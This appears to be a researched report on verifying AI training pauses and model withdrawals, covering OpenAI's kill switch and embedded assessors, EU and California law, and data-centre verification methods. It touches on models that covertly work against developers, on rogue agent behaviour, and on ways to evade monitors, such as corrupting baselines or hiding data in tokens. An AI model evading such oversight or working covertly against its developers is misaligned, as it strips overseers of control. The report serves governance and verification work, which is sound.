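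Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. His complaint says the company's responses contained "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to another outlet's report, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, had published its own technical report and an independent one, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records, though a protective order might keep them from the public.

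The most useful records to request may be those of Control Room, a central system that OpenAI says can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Every job must register and receive an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. A complete log would show which jobs ran during a pause, but there is no public sign that outsiders are allowed to see one. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the system to end a job. OpenAI announced Control Room after the resumption, so its logs may not cover the September pause.

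Even a full log would list only registered jobs. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system. An outsider would have to repeat that check or find physical evidence from the data centre.

### The embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. An embedded assessor, as OpenAI calls each of them, works with some of the company's internal systems and staff. The four have quite different assignments, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi set out:

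| Assessor | Question | Access | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Did the largest RL run to date produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records for that run | Terms agreed with OpenAI; a second, broader assessment under discussion |
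| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | What it calls "deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

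Nobody asked any of the four assessors to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Mowshowitz makes this criticism generally, and it applies directly to pauses. All four agreements also came more than six weeks after training resumed, so the assessors could examine the earlier pauses only through records.

METR might still come across useful evidence, because OpenAI has agreed to give it checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in the run. If that run was under way in September and the checkpoints have reliable dates, there should be a gap of about 11 days. This would be decent evidence that one run had stopped, but OpenAI would be supplying the files, and they would not cover other runs. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. The records it needs might show who was using which model in late September, if OpenAI's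 selection includes those dates.

The assessors would be better placed to check a future pause, and OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again. Suppose it announces one in January 2027, while Apollo's team is still there, and an employee wants to tell the team that a supposedly paused model is running. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries a report by NPR, reports that OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee without prior approval therefore couldn't discuss the model with the team in any depth without OpenAI's involvement.

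Apollo also couldn't freely publish what the employee said. thezvi quotes its rules, which let Apollo use information from staff discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

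The right to report a refusal is valuable. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had declined to attest that all the covered jobs had stopped, readers would have good reason to doubt the pause. But Apollo has to think of asking for that attestation, and its assignment gives it no particular reason to.

Transluce would have more trouble, because the models in a pause are often ones that OpenAI has never released, and Transluce may not share results about internal-only models with the public. Goodfire might notice that training had stopped, because its assignment includes monitoring training runs, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

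Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued that the arrangement contradicts Altman's pledge. He said it treats the auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to Pravda.ru, a weak source that mostly repeats NPR's report. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Mikita Balesni, another former OpenAI researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements to their access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all, when Altman had already committed to far more.

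Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx also said that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. This may be the most serious restriction for checking a pause. When a company stops a large part of its research, staff complain, ask for exceptions and tell each other when their jobs are running again. These messages are dated and written without an auditor in mind, and they would be very hard to fake for a whole research department.

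OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if that is true, an assessor with excellent access to one training run may be unable to tell whether another run has stopped.

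### Who can demand the records by law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use fairly strong powers under the AI Act over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU.

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, with or without independent experts, and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring such a request, supplying misleading information or refusing access. None of these articles allows the Commission to search a company's offices.

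These powers mostly don't cover internal research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Under Recital 97, part of the explanatory text, a company's own model may also fall outside the rules, but only if the company uses it purely internally, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. The long-horizon model was therefore probably outside the Commission's powers while only OpenAI's staff used it.

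Astra is a different case because OpenAI began releasing it in September. Once a model is on the EU market, its provider has to document its training, including the training time and computing resources listed in Annex XI. The Commission could plausibly use Article 91 to ask when Astra's training stopped and restarted. But the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the public might get its conclusion without the records.

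An order under Article 93 to withdraw a model would concern its availability on the market. Customers could test whether OpenAI had complied, as Simon Willison tested the withdrawal of Fable 5, but OpenAI could keep using the model internally.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim to have paused a dangerous model might well violate this rule. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report certain dangers to the attorney general, which gives them a safer option than talking to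 an assessor under OpenAI's rules.

SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. Developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, but they largely decide how much those assessors check. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after all of these pauses.

Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some US legislators have proposed a federal law requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's supporters in Congress. An auditor who confirmed that OpenAI had this ability would still need the company's records to find out whether it had used it.

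For now the main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and five other companies signed on 29 September, during the second week of the September pause. ITPro reports that OpenAI agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. An assessor could reasonably treat a pause as one of those controls and ask for the September stop orders and the logs of every job they covered. But the accord is voluntary, so a court would not enforce it if OpenAI refused.

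## Proposals to check from the data centre

A model needs chips, electricity and a network to answer requests. Researchers have proposed using all three as evidence of what a company is running, mostly to verify treaties between states. The same evidence might help to check a suspension, including a pause in a company's internal use of a model, which outsiders can't test by sending requests.

The early proposals concerned training. Shavit (2023) suggested in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the built-in software of AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Companies would keep enough records of each training run to prove how they had produced those weights, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

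Two surveys from July 2025 cover the use of models as well as their training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the task into checking that declared computing is what the operator claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes that operators commit to records of their computing, which a neutral data centre could later check without exposing anyone's secrets.

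| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody at the site | The site's size, and roughly which parts are running |
| Meter on the site's power supply | The site's owner or its electricity supplier | The total load at each moment |
| Current sensor on each chip | The site's owner | Perhaps the type of work |
| Monitors on the cables | The site's owner and the provider | Fingerprints of all traffic in and out |
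| Reports signed by chips | The chip maker, the site's owner and the provider | What each reporting chip ran |
| Recomputed answers | The provider | Whether sampled answers came from the declared weights |

### Electricity and heat

Satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds them better suited to monitoring construction than ongoing activity, because a finished data centre changes little on the outside. Estimates of the power capacity of xAI's Colossus site, based on its visible cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

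Heat is closer to a measure of activity. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a Texas site by the British company SatVu. The company says the image shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu released the image in December 2025 but had probably taken it in 2023, before its satellite failed. Such an image could show that a hall had gone cold, but not which model had been running there.

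A power meter records continuously, which makes it more useful. The following example, with illustrative figures, shows what it could say about one model. A site draws 100 megawatts on average, and one model takes 2% of the load. The provider withdraws the model, and nothing replaces it, so the load falls by 2 megawatts. But the site's daily average also varies with demand, with a standard deviation of 4 megawatts. If an observer compares the average of n days before the withdrawal with the average of n days after it, the random error in the difference is

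4 × √(2/n) megawatts

n has to be 32 for the drop to be twice as large as this error. The observer therefore needs about a month of readings before the drop and another month after it, with no other change at the site. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days, which is too short for this check.

The load might not fall after a suspension. Anthropic directed Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8, which also needs chips, and a provider can give any spare chips other work. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre that gives users' requests priority and runs batch jobs, such as training, on the remaining capacity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load, often for months, and inference as a load that varies randomly.

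Sites also grow. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the capacity of a data centre in Memphis rose from 490 megawatts in early April 2026 to 946 megawatts on 15 June, three days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Anthropic was due to start using the site that month and shares it with two other companies. In May it had also agreed to use all of a second, 340-megawatt site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. An outside observer would have been very unlikely to detect the loss of one model in either site's power readings.

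A halt of the whole 100-megawatt site would be obvious because the load would drop within minutes to what the cooling and idle equipment still used, far outside normal variation. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check that the hardware has no power. This would be convincing evidence that no model was running on those chips, but it would stop every other service there, and a copy of the model could still run elsewhere.

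### What finer power readings add

A sensor on an individual chip can distinguish types of work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip.

Their software learned from examples of each type. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work, inference and idling. The software raised an alarm at anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm gives only a rough rate, but if that rate held for each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

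An operator could also corrupt the recordings that set the monitor's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed a hidden training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

These sensors are of little use for checking the suspension of one model, because serving a suspended model is inference, just like serving a permitted one. A monitor that accepts Opus 4.8 might also accept Fable 5. Kimpson's experiment can't show whether a monitor could tell two models apart, because all its AI work used the same small 168-million-parameter design.

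Power readings are better suited to a claimed halt in training, such as OpenAI's. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step enormously, hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result.

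But the researchers had no readings from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector. The reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused may have a different cycle, since the model spends part of the time attempting tasks.

Another approach is to treat electricity as a budget. If an operator declares a certain amount of work, any unexplained energy could have powered hidden work. The trouble is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the limit on hidden work is roughly

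hidden work ≤ declared work × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work fills half of a machine's capacity and needs between 1.0 and 1.2 units of energy per operation. The operator runs it at 1.0, but the inspector has to allow for 1.2. If hidden operations need only 0.5 units each, the operator can hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 20% of the machine's capacity.

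Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter couldn't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule designed to evade detection hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, including an inspector who could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. That is still about three times the share of the model in the 100-megawatt example. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

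### Monitors on the cables

To serve a model to the public, a provider has to send answers out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would record all this traffic without letting an inspector read it. Where the traffic is unencrypted, the device calculates a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short string that identifies the data without revealing them. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the provider keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the provider has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where software checks the data without showing them to the inspector.

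Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because optical splitters give each a copy of what the other sends. The device also overwrites parts of each packet where the provider could hide a message, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry one.

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The same arithmetic applies to outsiders' probes, but the inspector can draw at random from everything that left the data centre. Small exceptions still take many checks to find. If 50 exempted accounts together receive one answer in every 100,000, the inspector needs about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those answers.

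Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. They argue from existing equipment that the necessary speeds are possible. They also assume that someone physically monitors the site, since a hidden radio link or an extra cable would bypass the device.

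The device would be much better for checking the withdrawal of Fable 5 from customers than a halt to internal use. It stops the results of hidden computing from being exported, but doesn't stop the computing itself. If an AI agent used a paused model to write code for another job in the same building, very little might pass through the monitored cables.

### Chips that report what they run

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already provide evidence about their own work. They support confidential computing, which lets one party run agreed software on private data and prove to another that the result is genuine. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which code that the parties could inspect ran on data they kept private from each other. Harack believes companies could use this approach at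 scale today. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers didn't intend it to withstand an attack by a country such as the United States or China.

To support a claimed suspension, each chip could sign a statement of which weights it had loaded. A report of Opus 4.8 would be good evidence about the chip that sent it, but not about chips that sent no report, and a model may need very few chips. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and each chip can hold 200 gigabytes. Five chips can store the model, and one server with eight chips could probably serve a small group of customers. The company filings that Epoch AI cites for Colossus 2 add up to about 440,000 chips, or 55,000 groups of eight. An inspector who picked groups at random would have to check 95% of them for a 95% chance of finding the one with the suspended model.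 Even then, the provider might move the model during the inspection.

Shavit's snapshots would have the same weakness. Occasional snapshots have a good chance of catching a large training run, which occupies many chips for a long time, but they could easily miss one server. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. A server reserved for 50 favoured customers is far below that scale.

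### Recomputing a sample of answers

Signed logs would give an inspector the most direct evidence of which model answered. The check would have four steps:

1. The provider gives the inspector a hash of the weights of each model it says it is running.
2. For each request, the provider logs the text, the settings, the model and the answer, and signs the log so that it can't change an entry unnoticed.
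3. The inspector chooses entries at random.
4. A trusted computer repeats those requests with the declared weights and compares the answers.

The same model can answer the same request differently, because tiny rounding differences can change the choice of a word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by recomputing answers with the same random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Honest answers then have to match the recomputed ones closely, which leaves a provider little room to use a different model. The basic method adds no overhead for the provider, and the researchers have released software for using it with vLLM, a program for serving models.

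Unlike outside users running identity tests, the inspector wouldn't need reference samples from the suspended model. If the log lists Opus 4.8 but Fable 5 produced the answer, recomputing the answer with Opus 4.8's weights should reveal a mismatch.

The provider wouldn't have to hand over its weights either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for proprietary models in which clients recompute selected parts of the work inside secure hardware. Mathematical proofs could in principle replace the recomputation, but they are still far too slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. At 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

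The main weakness of recomputing answers is that an inspector can only check those the provider has logged. A provider could log every answer from Opus 4.8 honestly, pass every check, and serve Fable 5 from another server without logging it. Monitors on the cables would partly fix this, because an unlogged answer would leave a hash that the provider couldn't match to a declared request. Combining recomputation with monitors is the most promising proposal for checking that a site isn't serving a particular model to outsiders, but it covers only sites with monitors.

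### Every chip and every copy

To confirm that nobody is running a suspended model, an inspector would need complete lists of the chips that could run it and the copies of its weights. For Fable 5, that would have meant checking the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's servers. Some Claude models also run in national security systems that Anthropic can't access. Destroying the copies isn't an option, because a suspension is meant to be reversible.

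Chips are the easier of the two to count. Harack and colleagues recommend that states track AI chips and the equipment for making them, and use satellites and intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites. They acknowledge that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones, so even a complete register of AI chips might not be enough. Baker and colleagues would also compare the declared computing at each site with the total estimated from power meters, but the A100 measurements show how much hidden work that comparison can miss.

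A model's weights are a file, so a provider can copy them without anything going missing. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with monitors on the cables and a check that recomputes the model's answers, a provider could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, because the check has to tolerate rounding differences. At a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the provider controls every answer. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could remove most of the leak, and some developers have already published such software.

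Harack and colleagues also list both a registry of models and licences to run a particular model. A suspension might then consist of withdrawing the licence, but this would only affect chips that enforce such licences.

The surveys propose addressing these gaps by combining several methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology and could reveal a hidden server that no sensor covers. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Embedded assessors might also find such evidence, if their terms let them look for it.

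### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could within a few years with serious effort. They thought monitoring devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New functions inside chips would take longer. Even with an accepted design, the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI computing. These chips would also be hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In April 2026 Harack still expected a more complete system to need "a few years of research, engineering, and policymaking."

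Baker and colleagues warned that operators would probably be able to get round the technical layers until research had advanced substantially, and their summary gave no date for that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperating, and that commitment may be harder to achieve than the engineering.

The published tests since then have been limited to one chip with a current sensor, simulated power readings, and a cable monitor that exists only as a design and a simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Software for recomputing answers is more developed, and a provider could start keeping signed logs with random seeds before any agreement required it. Without those logs, an inspector won't be able to recompute the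 answers the provider gave during a suspension.
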